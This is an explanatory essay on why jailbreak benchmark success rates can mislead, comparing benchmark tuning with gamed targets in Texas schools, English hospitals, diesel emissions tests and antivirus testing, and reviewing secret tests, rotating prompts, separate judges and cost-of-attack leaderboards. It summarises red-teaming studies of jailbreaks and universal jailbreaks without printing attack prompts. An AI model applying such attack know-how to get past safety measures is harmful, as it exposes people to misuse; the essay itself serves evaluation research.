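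Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on a dataset produces a perfect score on it and doesn't affect other scores, so a real developer would probably need more datasets than the table gives. Gordienko and colleagues did not study attack benchmarks, but an overall ASR is also a mean. Suppose attacks on system A succeed 40% of the time in two harm categories and 6% of the time in eight others, while attacks on system B succeed 5% of the time in all ten. The averages are 12.8% for A and 5% for B. If A's developer trains on the two weak categories until every attack in them fails, A's average falls to 4.8% and A ranks first, although B is still safer in the other eight categories. Where a paper reports results on a single list, a developer needs to train on only one dataset.

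### Thirty attacks, run again

*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reports the broadest check of published attack scores. Fang, Zheng and colleagues built a system of AI agents that read a paper about an attack and write a working version of the attack. They re-ran 30 attacks, each with the prompts and target model from its paper, and with the original judge where practical. The new ASRs were on average 0.26 points higher than the published ones. Individual differences ranged from −16 to +20 points and averaged 5.7 points in absolute terms.

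Most of the published scores are therefore reproducible, but they could still be overfitted, because the re-runs used the same prompts. The procedure also raised the average, because the agents tried to repair attacks that scored more than 10 points too low but did not correct those that scored too high. Without the repairs to six attacks, the average difference would have been one to two points below zero.

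Details missing from the papers made a larger difference. For five attacks, the agents' versions averaged 86.3% when the agents could consult the original code and 66.5% when they had only the paper. The published average was 77.0%. A team that rebuilds a rival's attack from the paper alone could therefore badly underrate it, which would make the team's own attack look better.

Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using AdvBench and a single judge. The attacks' published success rates average 84%, and 28 of the 30 come from tests on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. When the attacks were rerun this way, their average success rate was 74.5% on GPT-4o, 29.5% on the newer GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

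The lower rates on other models don't show that the published rates were wrong, since they were measured on different models. The rates may be lower because authors fitted their attacks to GPT-4 and GPT-4o, because OpenAI trained its later models to resist published attacks, or because those models are more robust in general. Results also varied widely around the averages. Six attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.1, but one succeeded 94% of the time. Half of the attacks never succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B, but one succeeded 82% of the time.

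### When models refuse almost every plain request

In November 2026, Bayoumi and colleagues dropped AdvBench and JailbreakBench from their comparison of defences because the undefended models already refused almost everything, with ASRs of 0.7% on AdvBench and 2.2% on JailbreakBench. Even a perfect defence could have lowered the AdvBench figure by only 0.7 percentage points. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when they can no longer use it to tell good systems from better ones.

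AdvBench is saturated only for plain requests. *Jailbreak Foundry* tested its 30 attacks on the same benchmark, and they still succeeded about three-quarters of the time against GPT-4o. A near-zero success rate for plain requests is even useful to attack developers, because they can credit almost every success to the attack.

Under the same judge, the two models complied with 34.0% and 21.7% of the requests in HarmBench, so their low rates on the older lists don't show that they had become safe in general. HarmBench's requests may be harder to recognise as harmful, or the developers may have trained their models on the older lists. Bayoumi and colleagues didn't test for such training.

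In the October 2026 comparison of judges, Llama 2-7B had an ASR of 0% on 50 plain AdvBench requests. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, days before the AdvBench paper appeared, so it was probably not trained on the AdvBench prompts. Ordinary safety training can evidently be enough to make a model refuse requests this blunt. Bayoumi and colleagues' models date from 2024, when AdvBench had been public for about a year, so they may have benefited from both safety training and exposure to the prompts.

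Researchers could estimate the effect of familiarity by writing new requests that are as blunt as the old ones. If a model refused 99% of the old requests and 90% of the new ones, familiarity could account for up to nine percentage points. They would also have to send each request more than once, because Llama 2-7B helped with some of the same 50 requests when it received them repeatedly.

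## Targets in schools, hospitals, car testing and security products

Few researchers have checked attack benchmark scores against an independent measure of robustness. People in other fields have worked to numerical targets for decades, and outsiders have sometimes measured the same goals independently. Examples from schools, hospitals, carmakers and security companies show how far an official figure can drift from the goal, and which remedies helped or failed.

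### State tests in Texas

In the 1990s Texas tested its pupils every year with the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the results counted towards teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared these gains with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of pupils across the United States. Teachers had little reason to prepare pupils for NAEP because it gives no scores for individual pupils or schools. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the test can cover much more of a subject than one pupil could answer in a sitting.

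The researchers expressed gains in standard deviations, which let them compare tests with different scales. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose by 0.31 to 0.49 on TAAS, depending on the racial or ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP, about as much as in the rest of the country. In fourth-grade maths, Texas improved more than the country as a whole on NAEP, gaining 0.25 to 0.43 between 1992 and 1996, but its gains on TAAS were much larger.

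The two tests also showed different trends in the gap between black and white pupils' scores. By 1998 the gap on TAAS had shrunk to about half the gap on NAEP, which had widened slightly. The state's education commissioner cited the narrower TAAS gap as an achievement. Some of the narrowing may have occurred because TAAS was too easy for the best pupils, whose scores had little room to rise.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the pupils had taken TAAS. The correlation between TAAS maths scores and scores on a different maths test was 0.46 for individual pupils but 0.02 for school averages. Averaging usually strengthens such correlations, and the school averages on the three other tests had correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with each other. The near-zero correlation may have arisen because some schools prepared for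 TAAS far more than others, so a school's average depended on preparation as well as ability. The 20 schools were not a representative sample, and the researchers were reluctant to draw conclusions from them.

Klein and colleagues thought narrow test preparation was a plausible cause of the statewide discrepancy too, but could not prove it. Texas published the questions after each test, and the next year's questions looked much the same. The researchers also mention documented cases of cheating, which is fraud rather than narrow preparation.

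They proposed audit testing, which means occasionally giving a different test to see whether the gains appear there too. Texas's education agency had already tried something similar, giving a nationally used test to a sample of pupils, who scored slightly above the national norm in most subjects. But each school chose which classes and pupils took part, and the agency did not report their TAAS scores, so nobody could check whether these pupils were typical.

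We therefore know that an audit measure exposed the problem in Texas, but not whether regular audits would have reduced it. Researchers can still disagree about what a good audit measure shows. Earlier that year, another team at Klein and colleagues' research institute, RAND, had used NAEP to praise Texas's results. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the two reports as directly conflicting, while Klein and colleagues point out that the reports addressed different questions with different data and methods. This dispute is about how Texas compared with other states, and does not explain why its pupils gained so much more on one test than on the other.

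### Waiting times in England

From 2001, the Department of Health in England gave each public health care organisation a yearly star rating based on about 50 kinds of target. A few key targets, many of them about waiting times, mattered most. The department published the ratings, and managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this approach "targets and terror".

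Reported performance improved sharply. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in hospital emergency departments, but by spring 2004 only 5.3% did. Ambulance services had been expected since 1996 to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but the target alone was evidently not enough, as some services managed only 40% in 1999–2000. After the target began to count towards star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70%.

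Officially, emergency departments saw 96% of patients within four hours in 2004/05, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had been seen that quickly. Inspectors also found signs of manipulation in ambulance response times. The number of responses normally declines fairly smoothly from one minute to the next, but some services had a spike at eight minutes, which suggested that staff had reclassified slower responses as just fast enough. The inspectors found evidence of such "corrections" in a third of ambulance services.

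Other responses to the targets changed patients' care, causing the damage to the measured activity that Campbell had warned about. Some hospitals cancelled operations and drafted in extra staff while the government was measuring their emergency departments. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours of arrival. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

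There is also good evidence of real improvement. The other countries of the United Kingdom had similar health services but no star ratings, so Bevan and Hood treat them as a natural experiment. According to official figures for March 2003, hardly anyone in England had been waiting more than twelve months for planned hospital admission, while the shares in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland were 10%, 16% and 22%. Waits in those three countries had generally not improved. The comparison is even closer for ambulances, because all four countries had the same target. Bevan and Hamblin (2009) explain in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* that only England made the target part of a ranking.

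English hospitals supplied their own waiting-list figures, so some of the difference may be false. Auditors who made spot checks at 41 hospital organisations found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. But that seems too little misreporting to explain the near disappearance of year-long waits. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine. LSE, Bevan's university, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins in an account of Bevan's research. Timmins had "no doubt" that the approach worked, and wrote that waits fell "sharply and steadily". The two views are compatible if waits fell a great deal, but by less than hospitals reported.

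Shorter waits do not show that care was good in other respects. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult intensive care. They wanted to keep targets but make them harder to game, by having independent auditors check the data and by making inspections less predictable. They compare such inspections to speed cameras, because drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are on. When they wrote, the government was instead moving towards self-assessment and fewer site visits, so their remedy had hardly been tried.

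### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

Regulators in Europe and the United States traditionally measured a car's exhaust emissions in a laboratory while the car followed a fixed driving pattern. A manufacturer had to pass this test to sell a car, but had much less reason to control emissions in ordinary driving, where regulators rarely measured them.

Volkswagen exploited this deliberately. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and turned on the full emission controls only during the test. In normal driving, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators uncovered the software in 2015 after independent analysis. Volkswagen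 later agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) draws on roadside measurements of exhaust from passing cars across Europe and concludes that every manufacturer was implicated in excessive diesel emissions. For a long time, NOx from new generations of diesel cars even rose while the legal limits became stricter.

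Much of this excess may have been lawful. In the *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), about 1.6 million people brought claims over diesel cars in the High Court in London. Both sides agreed that the cars did not have to meet the test's limits outside the test. The court ruled in July that a prohibited "defeat device" must sense some feature of the test and have the purpose of making the emission controls work better during it, so proving that the controls worked less well in other conditions was not enough. The court rejected most of the main allegations, but found against one device in Mercedes cars and one engine strategy in some Peugeot-Citroën models.

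Under this ruling, a manufacturer that designs cars to suit the test conditions, but not to detect the test, might not be breaking any rule, even if the cars harm air quality just as much. Similarly, a rule against filters that recognise a benchmark's prompts would not cover developers who keep improving a defence until it scores well on those prompts.

Changing the test was a more effective remedy. The European Union began to require a more realistic laboratory test and on-road measurements with portable instruments. Ježek Brecelj, Gregorič and colleagues (2025) drove behind cars in Slovenia in 2011, 2017 and 2023 and sampled their exhaust for *On-road vehicle emissions measurements show a significant reduction in black carbon*. Diesel cars approved under the on-road rules emitted 86% less NOx than those approved shortly before. TU Dresden's roadside data also show a reduction, with new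 diesel cars now approaching the low levels of petrol cars. Regulators use neither method to approve cars, so manufacturers had no reason to design cars to do well on either.

Older cars stay on the road for years, which delays the benefit. Across all the diesel cars that Ježek Brecelj and colleagues followed, the median NOx emission per kilogram of fuel was only 29% lower in 2023 than in 2017.

For carbon dioxide (CO2), the remedy has worked less well. European law limits the average emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, as measured in the laboratory. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, report that real emissions exceeded the official values by 4% for cars registered in 2001 and by about 37% for those registered in 2016. The 4% gap was a fault in the measure from the start. We would expect the gap to grow like this if manufacturers were learning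 to do well on an unchanging test, although changes in how people drive could also have contributed.

In 2017, a new laboratory test began replacing the old one. In fuel records that German drivers keep online, the gap between official and actual fuel use was down to 11–12% for cars registered between 2021 and 2023, but it had begun to grow again. New cars now also have meters that record their fuel use, and in that data the gap for cars with combustion engines, including ordinary hybrids, rose from 18% to 19% over the same period.

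Even direct measurements depend on how people process them. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* reports that the European Commission's first figures for cars registered in 2021 showed a gap of 23.7% for petrol and 18.1% for diesel. The petrol figure is noticeably higher than the 18% that Díaz and colleagues calculate for both fuels together.

Plug-in hybrids, which can run on either a battery or fuel, have by far the largest gap between official and real emissions. The official test assumes that people drive them on electricity much more than they do. In *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, the campaign group T&E analysed official data for cars registered in 2024 and found average emissions of 145 grams of CO2 per kilometre on the road, against 24 in the test. For cars registered in 2023, the figures were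 138 and 28, so official emissions fell while real emissions rose.

The on-board meters have made these gaps easy to see, and the latest European Environment Agency dataset covers about 9.9 million cars and vans. But the official laboratory values still determine whether a manufacturer meets its target, so carmakers have little reason to close the gap. The EU plans to further correct its assumptions about plug-in hybrids in 2027, and T&E reports that the car industry is lobbying to cancel the correction. Díaz and colleagues also want the EU to tighten a manufacturer's target whenever its gap grows.

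### Malware scanners and intrusion detectors

Independent laboratories test antivirus products against collections of malware and publish rankings and certificates. Vendors want good results, and a product can score well by storing the digital fingerprints of files already in circulation. But it may miss a new file that does the same damage. Testers can look for this weakness by freezing a product's updates on a certain date and using only malware that appeared later.

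Testers also need to know that they are testing the version customers use. In 2015, three laboratories accused the Chinese company Qihoo 360 of submitting software that behaved differently from that version. Their joint statement, quoted in Graham Cluley's *Revealed*, said that every product Qihoo submitted had a detection engine from another company, Bitdefender, switched on and Qihoo's own engine switched off. In the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*, the laboratories said that the customer version used Qihoo's engine and that they believed it gave considerably less protection.

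Qihoo denied supplying the laboratories with a different version. Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences* reports that it also argued that all Chinese antivirus companies adjust their software for Western laboratories because Western users behave differently online. The laboratories revoked all the certificates and rankings the company had earned that year.

Testers can obtain the product as a customer would, but this precaution might not have been enough here, because the laboratories found the altered settings even in versions on seemingly public parts of Qihoo's websites. Revoking the certificates removed misleading information from the market, but Qihoo then withdrew from the three laboratories' tests, so buyers could not get accurate scores from them.

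Antivirus testers face a version of the over-refusal problem, since a scanner that flagged every file would detect all malware. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2015* (2015) therefore measures how often products flag harmless files. It excludes false alarms supplied mainly by vendors, presumably because a vendor could otherwise send in harmless files that its rivals flag.

Intrusion detectors monitor computers and networks for signs of attack. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared detectors funded by DARPA, the American military research agency. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh questioned some of the methods and warned that they might have biased the results. The evaluators had published relatively little about how they validated their test data.

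McHugh criticised the quality of the test. This criticism doesn't establish a Goodhart effect, because it isn't evidence that anybody tuned a detector to the test. But a developer who tuned a detector to unrepresentative data could improve its score without making it better at protecting a real network. Varying the attacks would not help much if the ordinary traffic in the test was also unrealistic, because the false-alarm rate depends on that traffic.

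### How much of the improvement was real

In several of these cases, we can compare the change in the official measure with the change in an independent one:

| Case | Official measure | Independent measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth-grade reading in Texas, 1994 to 1998 | up 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations | up 0.13 to 0.15 |
| Emergency patients in England seen within four hours, 2002/03 to 2004/05 | about 90% to 96% | 69% to 77% |
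| Average CO2 from new European cars, 2018 to 2023 | down 28% | down 15% |
| The same, without zero-emission cars | down 16% | down 1% |
| CO2 from new plug-in hybrids, 2023 to 2024 | down 15% | up 5% |

Independent measures confirm between a quarter and just over half of the official improvement in Texas reading scores and in the CO2 average over all new cars. Applying these proportions to attack testing would be wrong, because the cases became well known for their discrepancies and are not a random sample of targets. The cases do show that a badly inflated score can still reflect some progress.

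In England the official figure and the figure from patients' reports improved by similar amounts. Bevan and Hood give 90% as the official level at 139 of 158 hospital organisations in 2002/03, so 90% is only a rough starting point. The official figure was about 20 percentage points higher than the patients' in both years. This suggests that it overstated how many patients hospitals saw in time, but not how much the service improved. Patients may misremember their waiting times, but if they do so in the same way every year, this would affect the level and not the trend.

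Even real improvement may not be due to the target. Reading in Texas improved no more than in the rest of the country, and Díaz and colleagues attribute the real fall in European CO2 emissions to the spread of battery electric cars. To find out what a target achieved, we also need a comparison group without it, such as the other British health services. An undefended model provides a similar comparison in a test of defences.

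The remedy worked best for diesel cars, where regulators made on-road performance a condition of selling the car. An audit measure can otherwise reveal a gap without giving anyone a reason to close it. In Texas, by contrast, the state test kept its consequences, and in Europe the laboratory value still determines compliance with CO2 limits.

But attaching consequences to an audit measure gives people a reason to game it too. NAEP was useful largely because no teacher's pay depended on it. If the EU adjusts carmakers' targets using on-board fuel data, manufacturers, who collect much of that data, will gain from low readings. Ježek Brecelj and colleagues describe how some vehicle owners have saved on maintenance by fitting devices that send false signals to the emission controls. Outsiders with their own instruments therefore still need to check the on-road NOx tests.

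This suggests using at least two independent measures for attack testing. A regulator or customer could base decisions on one that changes regularly, and keep another with no consequences attached to check whether the first still works. Whoever runs the second should choose the sample, rather than leave that to the organisation being tested, as Texas did with its schools. They should also test the same system that customers use.

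### Where attack testing differs

An independent measure of AI robustness goes out of date much faster than a measurement of a car's NOx emissions. Publishing an emissions result doesn't change the exhaust, but attackers can read about a robustness test, learn which methods worked and improve them. If someone publishes a new jailbreak, a chatbot can become easier to exploit overnight even though its developer has changed nothing. A sudden rise in successful attacks therefore doesn't prove that the earlier score was inflated.

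Measuring AI systems in use is also much harder than measuring cars on the road. The same instruments work on every car, and measuring fuel use doesn't require judging whether the fuel did any harm. A successful jailbreak, however, may look like an ordinary conversation, and the harm may happen weeks later and somewhere else. The developer of an open-weight model may never see the conversation. Even a developer that can count successful attacks would need to know how many people tried in order to calculate a rate.

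People who intend harm also try to avoid detection. Bevan and Hood discuss the English doctor Harold Shipman, who murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. Statistical monitoring of deaths, applied to the historical records, would have identified him in 1988. But Bevan and Hood think he would probably have stayed below the monitoring thresholds if he had known them. An attacker who knows how a developer looks for misuse could do the same, so a low incident count is weaker evidence than a low fuel meter reading.

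Averages are also more useful for measuring car emissions than for measuring robustness to attacks. The NOx in a city's air depends on the total from all its cars, so it makes sense to measure the average car's emissions. An audit that confirmed a low average ASR could still miss the one weakness that a determined attacker would use.

The likely direction of the error is also less obvious with an ASR. Schools, hospitals and carmakers all wanted their official figures to look good, so a reader could guess which way they were wrong. To make the same guess about an ASR, the reader first has to find out whether an attack's author or a developer produced it.

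Attack testers have one advantage over Klein and colleagues, who had to compare different groups of pupils four years apart because nobody can return a child to the state they were in before a test. A tester with access to a fixed version of a model can give it familiar and new requests on the same day, and repeat both as often as the budget allows. Checking the responses is the expensive part, because it may need much more expert time than marking a school test.

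## Benchmark designs that resist tuning, and their costs

Comparing a model's results on familiar and new requests only works if its developer hasn't seen the new ones. The simplest way to ensure this is to keep the test secret, so that nobody can train a model on its prompts or build its judge into a filter.

### Keeping the test secret

MLCommons keeps much of its jailbreak benchmark secret. Maple and colleagues publish the broad types of attack, the scoring rubric, the judging stages and the judge's measured error rates. They withhold the attack names, the transformed prompts and the code, and the judge's models, instructions and thresholds. Publishing these details could help people misuse a model or help developers raise their scores without making their systems more robust.

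They also withhold some results. They publish an overall grade and a Resilience Gap for each system, but they publish results for each kind of harm only as averages over all eight systems. Published results can't be withdrawn, so the team judged each disclosure by the worst harm it could realistically cause. For weapons of mass destruction, they expect never to publish more than the average. For other harms, they plan to publish each system's results once they can attach margins of error. Until then, a bank worried about fraud can't look up how each system handles non-violent crime.

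Keeping prompts secret also limits which systems MLCommons can test. It left out closed commercial models, and therefore some of the most widely used chatbots, partly because testing open-weight models let it control whether anybody kept a copy of the prompts.

The secrecy is also incomplete, because the 264 seed prompts come from a public practice set of about 12,000. A developer could train a model on that set and lower its rate of unsafe responses to plain requests. MLCommons intends to take future seed prompts from a private set.

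Google DeepMind has piloted a way to run secret tests on closed models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes testing a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a sealed computing environment, where the evaluators couldn't see the model's internals and Google couldn't see the test prompts. Previously, either the evaluators had to trust the developer with their prompts or the developer had to trust them with its model. MLCommons was a partner, so it may eventually be able to include closed models in its benchmarks. The method keeps the prompts secret, but they may still be unrepresentative, and the judge may still be inaccurate.

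### Who can check a secret test

By contrast, according to Maple and colleagues, JailbreakBench's developers require anyone submitting results to release their attack material openly, so that other researchers can reproduce the results.

Much of what we know about misleading ASRs comes from publicly available material. Chouldechova and colleagues, for example, could spot the harmless requests in a supposedly harmful list only because they could read it. If the list had been secret, readers would have seen only the high success rates.

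MLCommons instead offers access to the prompts, responses, human labels and scoring records to auditors and researchers it authorises. So far, one unnamed member organisation has reviewed the attack code. The team includes researchers from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, and two of the eight tested systems are Google's. There is no sign that anybody misused their access, but outsiders can't check, and an auditor with no ties to the consortium would be more convincing.

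Readers don't know which attacks MLCommons used, so they could not have found an error that MLCommons itself reported. One attack used a Qwen model to write its prompts, and the same model was among the eight tested systems, which may have made it look weaker than it was. The team noticed this only after running the test. Leaving out the attack could lower the model's unsafe-response rate under attack, R, by at most (1 − R)/10, because it was one of eleven attacks. If R were 30%, the limit would be 7 percentage points. The team calculated that the model's grade would stay the same without the attack.

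### How long a benchmark stays useful

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scored 26 benchmarks on how well they protect users from wrong conclusions. Its scoring system, BenchRisk, lists 57 ways a benchmark can fail and 196 precautions. The risk of each failure is its severity, from 0 to 1, multiplied by its likelihood, which starts at 1. Benchmarks earn points for precautions that reduce the risk.

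Developers who can run a test as often as they like can learn a lot about it from the scores, which is the problem the Ladder addresses. McGregor and colleagues gave this failure a severity of 0.8. They estimated that AILuminate, the general safety benchmark from MLCommons, makes it 70% less likely by restricting such runs. This lowers the risk from 0.8 to 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.56 points.

They then converted the points to a score from 0 to 100 for each of five qualities. One is longevity, how well a benchmark stays reliable over time, for instance when developers train on it. AILuminate scored 75 for longevity and ARC-AGI-Private, the secret version of a puzzle test, scored 52. No other benchmark scored above 28, and half scored 5 or less. The public version of the puzzle test scored 9. The 26 benchmarks did not include AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench or StrongREJECT.

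These scores reflect precautions, so they are only indirect evidence that secrecy works. McGregor and colleagues also looked at how quickly models had improved on seven of the benchmarks. Progress was slowest on ARC-AGI-Private, but they call the sample far too small to support conclusions. The scores also depend on judgement. When five reviewers scored one benchmark separately, all five agreed on only 117 of the 196 precautions.

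Some of the BenchRisk team helped to build AILuminate, the top scorer. They also helped to build two benchmarks that scored 0 and 21 for longevity, which makes simple favouritism less likely. A bigger concern is that the team plans to let benchmark developers score themselves without providing evidence. If buyers start to rely on BenchRisk scores, developers will have a reason to exaggerate their precautions.

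McGregor and colleagues recommend secrecy for benchmarks that people use to make real decisions, such as which product to buy. They don't recommend it for every benchmark, because researchers can improve models faster when they can download a test and study the individual items.

### Replacing the prompts

A tester can also replace the prompts regularly, so that training on old ones brings little advantage. The tester could then publish the retired prompts for others to check, unless they were too dangerous to release.

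Writing new prompts by hand is slow, so Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) automated it in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They used existing attack methods to turn 200 harmful requests from HarmBench into a large pool of prompts. They tried the pool on four small open models and kept the 500 prompts that worked on the most models. On ten other models, these prompts had an average ASR of 81.8%, compared with 53.1% for a random 500 from the pool and 18.4% for HarmBench's own requests.

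To see whether a new version would rank models the same way, they generated a second set with none of the 500 prompts from the first. The rank correlation between the two sets was 0.82, meaning that 4 of the 45 pairs of models changed order. The first set was new, so none of the models could have trained on it. This makes later tuning easier to detect, since it would be noticeable if a model did much better on the first set than on the second, relative to the other models.

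The set with the highest ASR was worse for comparing models than two other sets. Its 95% confidence intervals separated 71% of the model pairs. A set that spread its prompts more evenly over the 200 requests had a lower ASR, 73.3%, but separated 84% of the pairs, and the random set separated 87%. When most prompts work on most models, the scores bunch together near the top. Benchmark developers are therefore tempted to maximise ASR, much as attack authors are, because a high ASR makes a benchmark look powerful even if it has become less useful.

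New prompts from the same generator may not be different enough to prevent tuning. A developer could run the generator, train on thousands of its prompts and do well on every later version of the benchmark, while its model remained vulnerable to other kinds of attack. Adding new attack methods to each version would make such tuning harder.

Replacing prompts also makes it harder to compare scores over time, as with the Resilience Gaps from the two versions of the MLCommons benchmark. Testers can link versions by running both on a system that hasn't changed. For example, this reference system might have an ASR of 20% on the old version and 30% on the new one. If a later system has an ASR of 24% on the new version, it did better than the reference system on the same prompts, even though 24% is higher than the reference system's old score.

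MLCommons grades each system by dividing its unsafe-response rate by that of a reference system. A ratio of at most 0.5 is graded "Very Good", a ratio from 1.5 up to 3 is "Fair", and a ratio of 3 or more is "Poor". This method requires the reference system to stay available and unchanged, which is easier to ensure with open-weight models.

The ratio also depends on the judge, even if its error rates are the same for every system. Suppose the true rates are 10% for the reference system and 30% for another. The ratio is 3, so the second system's grade is "Poor". A judge that catches every unsafe response but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones would give measured rates of 19% and 37%. The ratio would then be 1.9 and the grade "Fair". A new judge could therefore change a system's grade between benchmark versions even if the system stayed the same.

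### Separate judges for searching and scoring

Fresh and secret prompts do not prevent an attack from exploiting a judge's mistakes. If the same judge guides the attack's search and assigns the final score, it will repeat any mistakes from the search when scoring.

Suppose a search ends with 100 responses that its judge accepts, and 60 of them are harmful. If the same judge gives the final score, all 100 count. A second judge that catches 90% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of the others would count 58. If it caught the same share of harmful responses but repeated half of the first judge's mistakes, it would count 74. Schwinn and colleagues found that language-model judges tend to make the same mistakes, so using two different models may not be enough. Human readers are safer, as are programmed checks where the task allows them.

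Even careful studies sometimes use the same judge to choose prompts and to score the results. When Nguyen and colleagues tested PAIR, Qwen3-30B both guided the search and gave the final score under the StrongREJECT rubric. PAIR scored lower under this judge than under the other two, so there is no obvious inflation, but a separate judge using the same rubric might have scored it lower still. In Zhang and colleagues' formulas, the same judge selects the prompts and scores the finished benchmark. Some of their 500 prompts may therefore have been selected because that judge tends to overrate their success.

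Prompts and models used to build a benchmark should also be kept out of the test. MLCommons chose its attack settings using about 15 prompts that it then left out of the test. It also had a rule against testing models that had helped to create attacks or judge responses, but it failed to apply this rule in the case of the Qwen overlap.

A second judge costs money and needs its own validation. It can also make an attack look weaker than it is. An attack found using a judge that checks for refusals will probably score badly under a judge that requires useful help, because the search did not optimise for that. Giving both judges the same written definition of success reduces this problem.

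### What a fuller report contains

Better reporting makes it harder to hide a favourable choice of attempts, baseline or judge, though it does not prevent tuning. Nguyen and colleagues recommend defining success explicitly, allowing every attack the same number of responses, validating the judge and reporting how failures accumulate over repeated attempts. In their paper on attack settings, Maple and colleagues also ask researchers to report the result of every setting tested.

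Suppose an insurer tests a chatbot, including its filters, on 200 new harmful requests. Its report would first describe the threat model. The attackers can send typed messages but can't see inside the model, they get up to 100 attempts per request, and an attack succeeds if the response gives usable help. A person has confirmed at least one success for every request counted in this table, which gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

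| Requests with at least one success | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, repeated | 2% (1–5%) | 5% (3–9%) | 9% (6–14%) |
| Adaptive attack | 8% (5–13%) | 24% (19–30%) | 41% (34–48%) |

The report would also give the refusal rate for harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, say 3%, with an interval of 1–6%.

The chatbot's developer could accurately advertise a rate of 2%, and the attack's author a rate of 41%, from the same test. The full table lets readers choose the column that fits the attacker they expect. It also shows that at 100 attempts the attack's success rate is 32 percentage points higher than that of repetition alone.

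The intervals account only for chance in which requests the insurer chose, not for successes that the judge missed. Looking for those requires people to read many responses. The bottom-right figure could involve up to 20,000 responses. If people read a random 300 of the unflagged ones and found nothing harmful, up to about 1% of the unflagged responses could still be harmful, or as many as 200.

Published results often contain only part of this information. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its test items private and tests whether 54 models will help with chemical and biological weapons. However, its headline figure is the chance that a single attempt breaks a model, so readers can't work out from it what a persistent attacker would achieve.

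Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public evaluations with the company's own adversarial test. The index covers both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, so a model can't do well just by refusing everything. But a single index can rise because a model answers more harmless requests without becoming harder to attack, so readers who care about attacks still need the separate results.

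### Putting a price on an attack

Some testers measure how much effort an attack takes instead of how often it works. *State of Jailbreaks* (Xander Davies, 2025) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute could jailbreak every leading model it tested, so a success rate that allowed unlimited effort would have been 100% for all of them. But the time needed varied widely, and for some models it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Expert time is an imperfect measure because it depends on the expert, and a team that has already broken one version of a model may break the next one faster.

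FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, measures the cost in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The score is the estimated cost of finding one with FAR.AI's tools, so a higher figure is better for the developer. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report, tested four models with random and expert-guided combinations of known techniques:

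| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

A price is easier to relate to real attackers than a percentage, since almost anyone could afford $58. But the prices are uncertain. With 18 successes in 1,000, the true share of universal jailbreaks for Gemini could plausibly be between 1.1% and 2.8%. If the cost is inversely proportional to that share, it could be between about $180 and $440. The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit, because the team found no universal jailbreak whose cost it could calculate. Timm and colleagues report that other ways of calculating the costs change the amounts but not the ranking.

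The prices are based on an attacker who combines techniques at random. On Grok, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones, so an experienced attacker would need far fewer tries. The test also leaves out adaptive attacks. The high prices for Claude and GPT are therefore weak evidence of how well those systems would resist a determined attacker who studies them.

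Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security because jailbreaks differ in severity. His objection is a good reason not to treat the price as an overall safety grade, and FAR.AI gives a similar warning. But differences in severity don't explain why two other models withstood the same attacks.

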